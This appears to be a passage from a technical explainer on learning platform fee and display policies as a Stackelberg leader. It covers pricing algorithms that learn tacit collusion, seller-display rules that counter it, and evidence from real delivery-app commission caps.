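The fixed queries are a weakness because the leader can act freely in situations the follower never asks about. A seller who asked only about the first year's fee would join at a fee of 1 and then face a fee of 4. The theorem still holds, since the platform's policy is the best one against that seller, but the seller is short-sighted. A more important weakness for platforms is that Gerstgrasser and colleagues have built pre-trained followers only for games with a single follower, and leave games with several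 interacting followers to future work. In a delivery market, a restaurant's best response depends on what other restaurants and diners do.

Without a pre-trained model, the response phase can take up most of the computation. If the buyers and sellers in Wang and colleagues' simulation needed 1,000 simulated years to settle after each policy change, the 30,000 episodes of the original training would take 30 million simulated years.

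### Other ways to allow for the response

Some methods calculate how the followers' behaviour changes with the leader's policy and use this directly. If the leader's policy has a parameter $\theta$ and the followers settle on behaviour $b(\theta)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial b}\,\frac{db}{d\theta}.$$

In the one-query game the terms are −1 and 2 × 1, the same two parts as in the table. Yang and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to followers who are still learning, by differentiating through an update of the followers' policies. With this method the leader doesn't need a long series of queries, but the method requires the followers' parameters and gradients. A simulator can supply these, but a real platform has no access to them.

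The followers' behaviour also has to change smoothly. The two-year seller joins only if the total fee is at most 2. At a total of 1.90, the formula shows only that a higher fee brings in more money, and a large enough step raises the total past 2, where revenue is zero. If the seller followed a logit rule instead, revenue would vary smoothly with the fee. The best total fee would still be 2, but the seller would join only half the time and the platform would earn 1 on average.

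Evolutionary search uses no derivatives. It makes random changes to the whole policy and keeps those that earn more. This method works with any followers but ignores what happened at each step of the game.

For large markets, a *mean-field* model replaces the individual followers with an infinite population of identical ones. Each follower responds to the distribution of the others, and no single follower affects it. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans and colleagues, 2025) trains the leader, one representative follower and an estimate of that distribution at the same time. The follower takes larger steps than the leader, so it can roughly keep up without a separate response phase for every policy. The paper proves that the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

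The guarantee is for a policy that no small change improves, which may not be the best one. It also assumes gradient alignment, which means that the part of the leader's gradient that leaves out the policy's effect on the population must be a good stand-in for the whole gradient. In the one-query game the corresponding part is −1 and the whole is +1, so the assumption fails in the kind of market where a platform gains by giving up money now to attract sellers. Treating followers as identical also limits what the result can show about regulation, because fee rules affected cheap, core and niche sellers very differently in Wang and colleagues' simulation. In an infinite population, one restaurant's closure has no effect on the others, but in a market of ten sellers it changes everyone else's choices.

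## Display rules for sellers that use pricing algorithms

The restaurants in Wang and colleagues' simulation never change their prices, but many real sellers use software to change theirs constantly. Of the vendors behind more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in 2015, over a third had automated their pricing, according to a survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Some pricing programs learn by trial and error, and two of them can learn to keep prices high without being told to. A platform can respond by choosing which sellers to show to buyers. Since the sellers are followers who learn, the Stackelberg POMDP can search for a good rule for this.

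### How pricing programs learn to collude

Calvano and colleagues used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. The state $s$ is the pair of prices from the last round, and the action is the seller's next price $p$. Each entry $Q(s,p)$ estimates the seller's discounted profit from charging $p$ now and pricing as well as it can afterwards. After each round the program updates the entry it has just used:

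$$Q(s,p)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit from the round, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, $\delta$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience. Suppose the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.25, and the best entry in the new state is 5.20. With $\alpha=0.15$ and $\delta=0.95$, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.25 + 4.94), or 5.03. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes tries a random price, less often as time passes.

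Buyers in this market follow *logit demand*. Each buys one product or nothing, and the share who buy from seller $i$ is

$$D_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{a_0/\mu}+\sum_j e^{(a-p_j)/\mu}}.$$

The sum runs over the sellers that buyers can see. Product quality $a$ is 2, the value of buying nothing $a_0$ is 0, and $\mu=0.25$ measures how much tastes differ between buyers. At a cost of 1 per unit, two sellers who each maximise their current-round profit charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 per round. If they acted as a single monopolist, they would charge 1.92 and earn 0.337.

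Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning parameters. Averaged over sessions, the programs gained between 70 and 90 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. In the setting they examined most closely, the programs gained 85 percent, the same as if both sellers charged about 1.77.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. Economists use "collusion" only for prices that sellers keep up by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. At a price of 1.77, each seller earns 0.321. A seller that cuts its price to 1.60 earns 0.351 for a round, a gain of 0.030. If the rival responds with a price war that takes both prices down to 1.47, a single round of it costs the seller about 0.10. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs punished a price cut for a limited time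 and then gradually returned to the old prices. In about half of the sessions, each program's pricing was a best response to the other's. When they set the programs to put little weight on future profits, so that punishment was no longer an effective deterrent, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, much of which could come from rounding on the price grid.

The programs don't communicate with anyone, and competition law typically targets explicit agreements. It is less clear how soon the problem would appear in a real market. In one typical setting, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about 19 months at one price change a minute. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) calls such learning impractical in real time, so a firm would train the program before using it. Better algorithms may remove the delay: *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026)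 studies a more advanced class that reached collusive prices much faster in some runs. However, a review in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) lists several studies in which the collusion was fragile. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) also finds that programs that set advertising bids as well as prices can settle below the competitive price when consumers' search costs are high.

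### Showing buyers only some of the sellers

A platform cannot see whether two sellers are colluding, but it controls which products buyers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied a rule that shows only the cheapest sellers. They judged it by *consumer surplus*, the average buyer's gain from the best available choice after paying for it:

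$$U=\mu\,\log\Big(e^{a_0/\mu}+\sum_j e^{(a-p_j)/\mu}\Big).$$

It rises when prices fall and when buyers have more products to choose from, so hiding a seller has a downside even if that seller is the more expensive one.

Whether the rule helps buyers depends on how the sellers behave. In the two-seller market, competing sellers charge 1.47 when both are visible, and consumer surplus is 0.715. If the platform shows only the cheaper one, competition lowers the price to the sellers' cost of 1, and surplus rises to 1.004 even though buyers see only one product. Sellers who collude perfectly would instead charge 1.80 and take turns being visible. Surplus would then be 0.291, lower than the 0.327 that buyers get from a cartel when both products are visible. Johnson and colleagues prove more generally that, as long as full collusion continues, showing fewer sellers lowers the collusive price by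 too little to make up for the lost variety.

Johnson and colleagues therefore added a rule with memory, which makes it harder for sellers to punish a rival's price cut. A seller that cuts its price gets extra visibility in later rounds too, as long as it does not raise its price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a small margin. Matching the cut is then not enough for a rival to win back the buyers. In theory, this makes collusion unsustainable even for very patient sellers. With Q-learning sellers, the simple rule sometimes raised consumer surplus by more than 35 percent and sometimes lowered it, while the rule with memory sometimes raised it by more than 75 percent. They also found that rules that help consumers can raise the platform's own profit, depending on how the platform earns its money.

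### Learning a display rule: the 2022 experiments

Both of these rules show only one seller when there are two, so buyers lose variety even after prices have fallen. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022) asked whether a platform could learn a better rule. Their platform sets a price ceiling and shows every seller at or below it. They compared a fixed ceiling with one that depends on the prices the sellers have just posted.

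The two sellers chose from only five prices, between 0.95 and 2.10, to keep the computation manageable. In each training episode, the sellers adapted to the platform's rule for 50,000 rounds, and the platform then received consumer surplus as its reward for 30 rounds. Across 50 runs, both kinds of rule brought consumer surplus to about 0.94, the level reached when both sellers are visible and charge 1.24, the lowest of the five prices that covers their cost. The learned rules clearly beat both of Johnson and colleagues' rules. A platform that learned at the same time as the sellers, and was rewarded in every round, did not beat the rule with memory.

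The sellers had not finished learning in these episodes. After 50,000 rounds they were still choosing random prices about 60 percent of the time, so Brero and colleagues switched off the random choices while measuring surplus. A seller with a 125-entry table needs far less training than one with 15 prices and 3,375 entries, but the scores for the learned rules are still less well supported than those for the hand-designed rules, which the researchers measured after the sellers had settled.

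In the main experiments, the critic could see the sellers' tables and how often they experimented. Brero and colleagues also trained the platform without this private information, which made almost no difference. They suggest that the ceiling predicts the outcome well whatever the sellers' tables contain. In further checks, the method also worked when sellers restarted their learning at random moments, and when the platform's reward used only prices and the number of visible sellers. However, the platform had to respond to each pair of prices in the same way throughout an episode. When it drew a new ceiling every round, the sellers faced too much noise to learn a good response, and the learned rules did no better than the hand-designed ones.

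Training without private data still requires a simulator, because the 50 million rounds in one run would take 95 years on a real platform at one price change a minute.

A more serious weakness is that the learned cap fails when costs rise. If the sellers' cost goes from 1.00 to 1.38, they lose money at every price below the cap. They charge more, the platform shows neither seller, and consumer surplus is zero. A ceiling that depends on posted prices could avoid this by rising when both sellers charge more. The original training did little to encourage this, because the platform collected its reward only after the sellers had settled on low prices. Brero and colleagues therefore made the sellers post random prices in 40 percent of the reward rounds. The resulting price-dependent rule showed expensive sellers much more often, and it kept working at costs of 1.38 and 1.67 while still holding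 prices down at the original cost. The single cap did badly at the new costs even with this training, because no single cap suits both cheap and expensive products.

### Sellers whose costs the platform cannot see

In the October 2026 paper, Gerstgrasser and colleagues made the unknown cost part of the problem from the start. Two sellers choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.0 to 2.1. Both have the same cost, either 1.0 or 1.5 with equal probability, which they know but the platform does not. The platform commits in advance to a table that gives a ceiling for every pair of posted prices. In practice, each entry determines whether the platform shows both sellers, only the cheaper one, or neither. A seller at the lowest price, 1.0, is always shown. With 120 different pairs, there are about $7\times10^{51}$ such tables.

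Each training episode uses the two phases described earlier, with Q-learning as the response procedure. The sellers learn against the platform's table until neither has changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds. They do this once at each of the two costs, and the platform's reward is the average of the resulting consumer surpluses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained 25 platforms in separate runs, each of which tried 10,000 tables.

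The paper compares the learned tables with three alternatives. The fixed cap shows every seller priced at or below 1.55, the best of the 15 possible caps. The clipped-minimum rule, which is designed by hand, uses the lower of the two posted prices as the ceiling but keeps the ceiling between 1.31 and 1.55. Those two bounds were the best of 120 combinations. Random search tried 10,000 random tables and kept the best. The table below gives consumer surplus, measured with fresh sellers.

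| Rule | Cost 1.0 | Cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |
| Fixed cap | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Learned, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Clipped minimum | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned, median of 25 runs | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

On average the learned tables beat the fixed cap by 8.4 percent, but they did worse than the hand-designed formula by more than chance would easily explain. Five of the 25 runs pulled the mean down, scoring between 0.54 and 0.58, which is below the fixed cap. The other twenty scored between 0.65 and 0.76. A platform that trained only once would therefore have had a one in five chance of getting a rule worse than the fixed cap, which it could have found by testing 15 numbers.

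A platform that can do many runs can do better by testing the finished tables and keeping the best. The table with the highest validation score reached 0.755 with new sellers, 2.6 percent above the clipped-minimum rule. That is a modest gain for 25 runs, given that an economist who already knew the right form for the rule had only 120 versions to compare. When nobody supplies the form, guidance matters a great deal, since random search did worse than the simple cap even after 10,000 tries.

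### How the best rules work

The clipped-minimum rule is the easier one to follow, and the best learned table treats equal prices in exactly the same way. When the two prices differ and at least one of them is above 1.31, the platform shows only the cheaper seller, provided it charges no more than 1.55. When both prices are at or below 1.31, it shows both. Suppose the cost is 1.0 and both sellers start at 1.55. The demand formula gives these profits per round:

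| Price both sellers charge | Profit of each | Profit from going one price step lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.254 | 0.421 |
| 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.361 |
| 1.39 | 0.188 | 0.295 |
| 1.31 | 0.152 | 0.133 |

When both sellers charge 1.55, 1.47 or 1.39, a seller that undercuts the other becomes the only one buyers see, and its profit rises sharply. At 1.31, undercutting lowers its profit, because the rival remains visible and the extra buyers don't make up for the smaller margin. If it raises its price instead, buyers no longer see it and it earns nothing. Both sellers therefore stay at 1.31, where both are visible and consumer surplus is 0.867.

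If the cost is 1.5, the sellers stop lowering their prices sooner. The lowest price that covers this cost is 1.55, and any higher price is over the ceiling. Both sellers charge 1.55, and consumer surplus is 0.643, the highest possible unless sellers trade at a loss. The platform doesn't have to work out the sellers' cost, because that cost determines how low they are willing to price.

Among the 120 combinations, a rule with no lower bound scored worse than the one with a lower bound of 1.31, even though the bound looks like a concession to the sellers. Without it, sellers could raise their one-round profits by undercutting each other until prices reached 1.16, where consumer surplus at the low cost would be above 1.0. But the pricing programs evidently did not settle reliably at those low prices, so someone who had calculated only the one-round incentives would probably have chosen the wrong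 rule.

Even with the bound, the sellers' learning matters. Under the clipped-minimum rule, low-cost sellers reached 1.31 in 20 of 25 tests and got stuck at 1.47 or 1.55 in the other five. Under the best learned table, they reached 1.31 in all 25. The two rules differ in about a third of the cases where the sellers post different prices. Those cases hardly arise once prices have settled, but they change the profits that sellers see while experimenting, which steers them to the lower price. A formula designed around the final outcome would miss this effect. Because the advantage comes from how Q-learning sellers experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether it would hold against sellers who learn in another way.

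The rules prevent collusion, but they also push the price down to 1.31, below the 1.47 that competing low-cost sellers would charge if both were always visible. High-cost sellers are affected much more. Under ordinary competition they would charge about 1.90 and earn 0.150 per round, but under the rule they earn 0.023. Sellers in this model have no fixed costs and cannot leave the platform. Wang and colleagues' restaurants close after two months without a profit, so a display rule that left them so little might raise consumer surplus for a while and then drive them out of the market.

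### Buyer messages and an arcade game

In one of two further tests of the method, Gerstgrasser and colleagues sold a single item to two buyers, and letting the buyers send messages raised welfare from 0.38 to the maximum of 0.44. Buyer 1 values the item at 0.2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 otherwise, and Buyer 2 values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. Without messages, the best plan offers the item to Buyer 2 at 0.2 and, if Buyer 2 refuses, gives it to Buyer 1 for free. This plan fails when the values are 1 and 0.4, because Buyer 2 accepts before the seller learns that Buyer 1 wants the item more. If each buyer first says "low" or "high", the seller can offer the item to Buyer 1 first, at 0.4, when both say "high". Buyers have no reason to lie. For example, a Buyer 1 who values the item at 1 expects to gain 0.8 by saying "high" and only 0.5 by saying "low", because a "low" message lets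 Buyer 2 take the item half of the time. In harder markets with five possible values per buyer, only a fifth of the runs reached maximum welfare at their best point, and none did at the end of training.

The other test is an ammunition trade in Space Invaders, in which both players start without bullets. The seller receives five bullets at random moments during 200 moves, and a sale goes through if its price is no higher than the buyer's stated maximum. A point in the game is worth ten times as much to the buyer as to the seller, so there is a gain from trading. The pre-trained buyer buys all five bullets at prices up to 0.5 and none at a price of 1. When the seller leads, the mean price is 0.656, and the payoffs are 3.28 for the seller and 1.02 for the buyer. When the buyer leads, the mean price is 0.235, and the payoffs are 1.17 for the seller and 2.43 for the buyer. All 25 leaders in each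 role faced the same pre-trained follower, so the experiment measures the value of leading against that one opponent. A follower trained separately might bargain differently.

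## Checking the model against real markets

Wang and colleagues check their simulated market against one real event, the jump in delivery-app orders when American cities asked people to stay at home in March 2020. In the simulation, orders through the platform also rise by around 50 percent when off-platform friction goes up, and they plot this next to a similar rise in Atlanta. They describe the match as a basic validation of the model's dynamics.

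### The surge in orders

*COVID-19 and Digital Resilience* (Raj, Sundararajan and You, 2020), an early draft of the study behind the Atlanta plot, counted Uber Eats orders at small and medium-sized restaurants in five cities from February to the start of May 2020. Total daily orders rose by 51 percent in San Francisco but by only 3 percent in New York, a rise that could be due to chance. Restaurants that stayed open received 43 percent more orders a day on average. That increase ranged from 21 percent in Miami to 60 percent in San Francisco, and was 37 percent in Atlanta. A simulated rise of almost any size up to 60 percent would have matched some number in this draft, although Wang and colleagues call Atlanta representative of the other cities.

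New York's total barely moved because 38 percent fewer restaurants were open on the app, and those that remained shared the orders. New restaurants were also joining, and sign-ups across the five cities were 128 percent higher in March than in February. In the simulation, no new sellers join and closed sellers never reopen. Raj and colleagues had no unaffected city for comparison, so their figures include the effects of everything else that changed that spring, such as people avoiding grocery shops.

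Even a perfect match would provide little evidence of how buyers and sellers respond to fees, which the regulation experiments depend on. Suppose subscribers send 100 queries in a normal month and buy 60 meals through the platform and 40 directly. A lockdown makes nearly all direct orders worthless to them. If 30 of the 40 move to the platform, its orders rise by 50 percent. This increase follows from the buyers' rule for a single purchase, which does not involve the subscription fee, so it would be the same whether a higher fee drove away 5 percent of subscribers or half of them.

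### What happened when cities capped commissions

Real regulations provide a harder test. In the simulation, capping only the referral rate led the platform to raise its subscription fees, and more buyers and sellers stayed off the platform. By June 2021, more than 70 local governments in the United States had capped delivery commissions, most at 15 percent, so economists could measure how real platforms responded.

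Li and Wang (2024), in *Regulating Powerful Platforms*, studied 14 cities and states that introduced caps between April and July 2020. They used *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change in a restaurant's business after a cap and subtracts the change over the same weeks at restaurants in places without one. They compared against 54 localities that adopted caps later, since these resemble the early adopters more than places that never adopted them. They measured orders with location data from about 35 million phones, counting any visit under 20 minutes as a takeout or delivery pickup, and measured sales with Visa card records.

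Independent restaurants, which the caps were meant to help, lost 2.5 percent of their takeout orders and 3.9 percent of their sales net of commission. Chain restaurants gained 4.5 percent on both measures. The platforms had 6.8 percent fewer transactions and 17.9 percent less commission income.

Li and Wang also recorded, week by week, which restaurants one large platform displayed on its page for each city. After a cap, the share of restaurants from neighbouring, uncapped cities rose by 3.5 percentage points, and the share of independents fell by 1.3 points. The average delivery fee rose by about 40 cents, and the expected wait by a minute. Independents' platform sales fell by 2 percent, but after the lower commission they took home 4.2 percent more from those sales. They still lost out because their own takeout sales fell by 2.9 percent, which Li and Wang attribute to fewer people discovering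 them on the app. The simulation cannot reproduce this effect because its buyers never learn about new sellers.

Li and Wang's account of the platforms' motives is less certain than these measurements. They estimate that halving the commission rate for independents would have cut the platforms' commission income by 30 percent, and that the platforms' responses limited the loss to 17.9 percent. But with platform sales down 2 percent, a halved rate would have cut commission income from independents by about half, and that income fell by only 26 percent. The figures better fit an average rate that fell from about 20 percent to 15 percent than one that fell from 30 percent to 15 percent. If the rate did start near 20 percent, the platforms would have lost about 15 percent of their commission income had they not responded.

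A second doubt is whether the caps exempted chains. Li and Wang write that the caps covered only independent restaurants, which would give platforms a reason to favour chains. But Sullivan (2025), in *Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market*, counts chain exemptions in only 19 percent of the caps introduced before 2022. If many of the chains in Li and Wang's data were also capped, something else may explain part of the chains' gains, such as a preference for familiar brands during a pandemic.

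Sullivan compares ZIP codes with caps of 15 percent or less to ZIP codes without caps, from January 2020 to June 2021. Consumer fees rose by about 28 percent on DoorDash. The estimated increases of 7 percent on Uber Eats and 14 percent on Grubhub are too imprecise to rule out no change. Platform orders fell by about 6 percent, and orders placed directly with restaurants rose by nearly 5 percent. Restaurants joined more platforms, and listings per resident grew by 9 percent.

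Restaurants also changed their prices. Sullivan estimates that a meal costs 21 percent more on DoorDash than directly from the restaurant when the commission is 30 percent, and 9 percent more when it is 15 percent. Diners therefore paid more in fees but less for the food.

Sullivan built a model of 14 metropolitan areas to work out who gained overall. In the model, platforms set fees, restaurants choose platforms and prices, and diners choose where and how to order. The table shows the effects of a 15 percent cap after each successive response, in dollars per order placed before the cap.

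| Responses included | Restaurants' gain | Consumers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower commission only | 4.04 | none |
| And higher consumer fees | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| And more restaurants on the platforms | 2.28 | 2.39 |
| And lower menu prices | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Restaurants keep less than a quarter of the initial gain because they compete the rest away. Restaurants and consumers together end up 46 cents ahead, but the platforms lose more, so total welfare falls. A cap between 23 and 30 percent does raise welfare, by at most 6 cents an order. Sullivan finds a much larger gain, $1.81 an order, when the regulator holds consumer fees at their present level and lowers commissions until the platforms break even.

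The last result agrees with the simulation, where capping every fee worked and capping only one did not. This agreement is some evidence for the simulation's result, because Sullivan's model uses different assumptions and data. But it isn't confirmation from a real market, because no city in these studies capped both sides' fees.

### Where the simulation and the evidence part

| | Simulated cap on the referral rate | Real commission caps |
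|---|---|---|
| Other fees | Subscription fees rise | Consumer fees rise |
| Buyers | More stay off the platform | Platform orders fall by about 6 percent |
| Sellers | More stay off the platform | Listings rise by 9 percent |
| Matching | Fixed at the best match | Shifts towards chains and neighbouring cities |
| Menu prices | Fixed | Fall on the platforms |

The simulation was right in its main prediction, that a platform losing income from one fee will raise another. It got the sellers' response wrong because the simulated platform could recover the lost income through a flat seller fee, while the real platforms charged diners more. A regulator who relied on the simulation would have expected a commission cap to drive restaurants away from the apps.

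The disagreement over matching is more serious, since the simulated fee freeze depends on letting the platform match as it likes. In the simulation, a seller's monthly subscription was worth as much to the platform as 40 sales, so the platform sent orders to struggling sellers to keep them subscribed. Delivery platforms earn money from restaurants mainly through commission on each order, so a restaurant that pays a lower rate is less profitable to recommend. Li and Wang's records suggest that the platform recommended such restaurants less. The simulated freeze applied the same referral rate to every seller, so it gave the platform no such reason to favour some sellers over others. A freeze on a real delivery platform might therefore need a rule against penalising the restaurants it protects. Li and Wang suggest auditing what platforms promote.

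The simulation's most important outcome, the share of sellers that close, has not been tested against real data. Li and Wang measure visits and sales rather than closures, and Sullivan assumes that the set of restaurants does not change. The simulation also cannot reproduce the usual 15 percent cap exactly, because its referral rate moves in steps of 10 points, so the cap would act as a 10 percent cap.

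The simulated platform also has no rivals, whereas in mid-2021 DoorDash held 59 percent of the American market and Uber Eats 26 percent. Sullivan calculates that if all the platforms maximised their joint profit, consumer fees would rise by $3.50 an order and commissions would fall by 5.8 percentage points. A single platform would therefore set a noticeably different mix of fees from competing platforms, even without regulation.

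Wang and colleagues say that such simulations cannot guide real policy until researchers find principled ways to calibrate them with market data. The real fee caps now provide some targets for calibration. Under a 15 percent cap, a recalibrated simulation should show platform orders falling by about 6 percent and listings rising by about 9 percent. Both changes, unlike the lockdown surge, depend on how people respond to fees.

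### New York loosens its cap

New York City's cap allows 15 percent for delivery, 5 percent for other services and 3 percent for card payments, or 23 percent in all. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the limits began as a temporary measure and became permanent in August 2021. DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats sued the city, arguing that the caps violated their right to negotiate contracts and forced them to operate at a loss.

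The city has since relaxed the law. A bill passed in committee by five votes to one on 1 May 2025 (citymeetings.nyc, *Committee on Consumer and Worker Protection*, 2025) lets platforms charge another 20 percent for "enhanced services" if they also offer a basic service (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 762*, 2024). The full Council also approved the bill, so platforms could charge up to 43 percent of an order in total (Restaurant Business, *New York City Council votes to lift cap on delivery fees*). In June the companies agreed to drop their lawsuit once the city had adjusted the law (Bloomberg Law, *Uber, DoorDash Settle Delivery Fee Cap Dispute With New York*, 2025). The city still enforces the limits. In April 2026 it announced a settlement that requires the delivery app HungryPanda to comply with them and certify its compliance every year (City of New York, 2026).

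Restaurants disagreed about the change. One group called an earlier version of the bill a "pay to play" scheme, Restaurant Business reported. A restaurant that spends $9 making a $30 meal keeps $14.10 if the platform charges a total of 23 percent and $8.10 if it charges 43 percent. To earn as much with the enhanced service, the restaurant would need 74 percent more orders. If it declines the service, the platform earns $6.90 from its order and $12.90 from the same-priced order at a rival that bought the service, so the platform gains by recommending the rival whenever the diner would accept either.

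New York offers a test that the 2020 caps did not, because its cap is looser and no lockdown is distorting demand. If the platforms' recommendations favor restaurants that pay more, restaurants on the basic service should lose visibility to those that pay for the enhanced one. Researchers could also see whether diners who moved to direct ordering under the cap return to the platforms when fees change, which would help measure inertia.

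### When people's rules change with the policy

Even a model that fits past caps perfectly could fail under the next one. The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). A statistical relationship between a policy and people's behaviour reflects decisions that people made while expecting that policy. When the policy changes, people's expectations and decisions change too, so the old relationship no longer holds. In their objection to control theory a year later, Kydland and Prescott applied the same idea to a planner who would like to break a promise.

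The share of members who reconsider their subscription each month can depend on how often the platform changes its fees. Suppose a platform has kept its fees steady for years, and only one restaurant in five checks each month whether membership is still worth the fee. A modeller estimates that share from the records and finds that a fee rise would drive away 80 percent of the restaurants that check, or 16 percent of all members. A platform that uses this estimate will conclude that it can change fees monthly and lose few members. But once fees change every month, restaurants have a reason to check every month, and up to 80 percent of all members could leave.

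Lucas's answer was to model what does not change with policy, such as tastes and costs, and to derive behaviour from that. Sullivan's model partly does this, since its restaurants weigh the profit from joining a platform against the cost. But it also contains a parameter for how much restaurants take commissions into account when they set prices. Sullivan offers three reasons why they may not do so fully: platforms encourage low prices, managers make mistakes, and diners resent higher prices online. Platforms could respond to a cap by changing how they encourage low prices, and managers could learn from their mistakes. The lower menu prices in the last row of the table above depend partly on this parameter staying the same.

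### What one wrong number costs

In the one-seller market, the planned policy, in the first row below, fell well short of its forecast when a departed seller returned after a low fee with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6. The other policies held up better, as their values from "on" show:

| Policy | Expected (0.6) | Actual (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| High when on, low when off | 63.4 | 47.3 |
| Always low | 55.1 | 50.3 |
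| Low when on, high when off | 50.4 | 50.4 |

The planned policy now earns less than charging the low fee all the time. The platform loses only about 3 by choosing the wrong policy, but its forecast is off by 16. The forecast error matters more to a regulator, who would have expected the seller to be on the platform half the time, when it would be there a quarter of the time.

A leader who chooses the policy with the highest predicted value is particularly exposed to such errors, because a policy can rank first either because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose 100 policies are all truly worth 50, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The policy that looks best will be predicted to earn about 62.5 on average, but it will earn 50. This gap grows as the leader compares more policies.

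Reinforcement learning tries more policies than a person would, so it can find ones that nobody would have thought of because they make sense only in the model. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, a seller that does not happen to reconsider its subscription stays on the platform and cannot decline an order. The platform could therefore raise the referral rate to 100 percent in the last month and collect the whole price of every meal those sellers sell. Real restaurants would stop accepting orders that evening. Raj and colleagues describe how restaurants on Uber Eats mark themselves unavailable whenever they like.

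### Reducing the error

The platform's own records are unreliable evidence of how people respond to fees, because the platform chose those fees with demand in mind. Suppose it charges 2 in normal months, when 60 percent of restaurants subscribe, and 4 in a lockdown, when 70 percent do. Judging by the records alone, higher fees seem to increase subscriptions. But if 90 percent would have subscribed in the lockdown at a fee of 2, the higher fee reduced subscriptions by 20 percentage points.

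Fee changes that are as good as random avoid this problem, and a law can provide them when its timing has little to do with local demand. Sullivan uses the caps this way, choosing the diners' sensitivity to fees so that the model reproduces the measured fall in orders. But cities adopted the caps during a pandemic rather than at random, so the method works only if demand in capped and uncapped places would have moved together without the caps, after adjusting for differences such as infection rates. The estimates are also most reliable for fees close to those that people faced.

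When the evidence is consistent with a range of possibilities, the platform can train against all of them. In the one-seller market, suppose that return probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 are equally likely. The platform would still choose the planned policy, which earns 55.4 on average, compared with 52.7 from always charging the low fee. If the platform wants to maximize its earnings in the worse case, it charges the low fee when the seller is on and the high fee when it is off, which earns 50.4 with either return probability. If the seller turns out to be the responsive kind, the platform earns 13 less than it could have. A network with a memory can do better than any of these fixed policies because it can learn during the year which kind of seller it faces. Training over a range protects only against errors that the modeller thought to include.

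Small live trials can narrow the range of plausible return probabilities. In the one-seller market, the planned policy is best whenever the true probability is above 0.29. If about 100 low-fee offers to absent sellers gave an estimate of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.04, so a true value of 0.29 would be unlikely. Each offer costs the platform 1 in revenue that month if the seller is off the platform, which is little compared with the cost of a bad policy.

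Trials on a platform are complicated because participants affect each other. If the platform offers a discount to half of a city's sushi restaurants, those that join will take orders from the other half, and comparing the two groups will count the moved orders as a gain. The platform can avoid this by assigning the discount city by city, but then it needs many cities. Researchers face a similar problem when a cap's effects cross a border. If a platform responds to a cap by promoting restaurants in the next town, and that town is in the comparison group, the cap's harm to local restaurants looks larger than it is.

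After launch, the platform can re-estimate its follower model from new data, but it may not discover that it has underestimated the return probability. If it overestimates the probability, it keeps making low-fee offers to absent sellers and soon finds that most of them fail. If it estimates 0.2 when the true probability is 0.6, it charges absent sellers the high fee and never makes the low-fee offers that would reveal the error. It earns exactly the 50.4 it expected, when it could have earned 63.4. To detect this kind of error, it needs to make some low-fee offers even though they look unprofitable.

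### Retraining in a market that reacts

Re-estimation assumes that followers' response is fixed. If followers respond to the policy itself, each new policy changes the data that the platform trains on next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for forecasts, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends it to planning over many periods.

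Write $M(\pi)$ for the market as it behaves when policy $\pi$ is in force, and $V(\pi';M(\pi))$ for what a policy $\pi'$ would earn in that market. Two different policies could then deserve to be called the best:

$$\pi_{\text{stable}}\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';M(\pi_{\text{stable}})),\qquad \pi_{\text{opt}}\in\arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi;M(\pi)).$$

A stable policy is the best response to the market it creates, so a platform that retrains on its own data has no reason to change it. The Stackelberg leader chooses the optimal policy, which earns the most once the market's reaction is counted.

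The one-seller market shows how far apart they can be. Let $h$ be the probability that the platform charges a member the high fee. Suppose a seller who has left returns after a low fee with probability $0.6-0.4h$, because sellers who expect high fees are more reluctant to come back. After every change of policy, the platform measures this probability accurately and then retrains.

If the platform starts by always charging the low fee, it measures a return probability of 0.6 and switches to the planned policy, which charges members the high fee. The return probability then drops to 0.2, so at the next retraining the platform charges members the low fee and absent sellers the high one. That brings the probability back to 0.6, and the platform returns to the planned policy. It alternates forever between these two policies, which would be worth 47.3 and 50.4 if each were kept in place.

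Smaller steps end the cycle. The platform then settles on charging members the high fee 78 percent of the time, with a return probability of 0.29 and a policy value of 52.0. This outcome is stable, but the platform would earn 56.6 if it committed to charging members the high fee only 28 percent of the time. It cannot get there by retraining, because each time it looks at its data, it sees sellers returning quite readily and concludes that it should charge members more.

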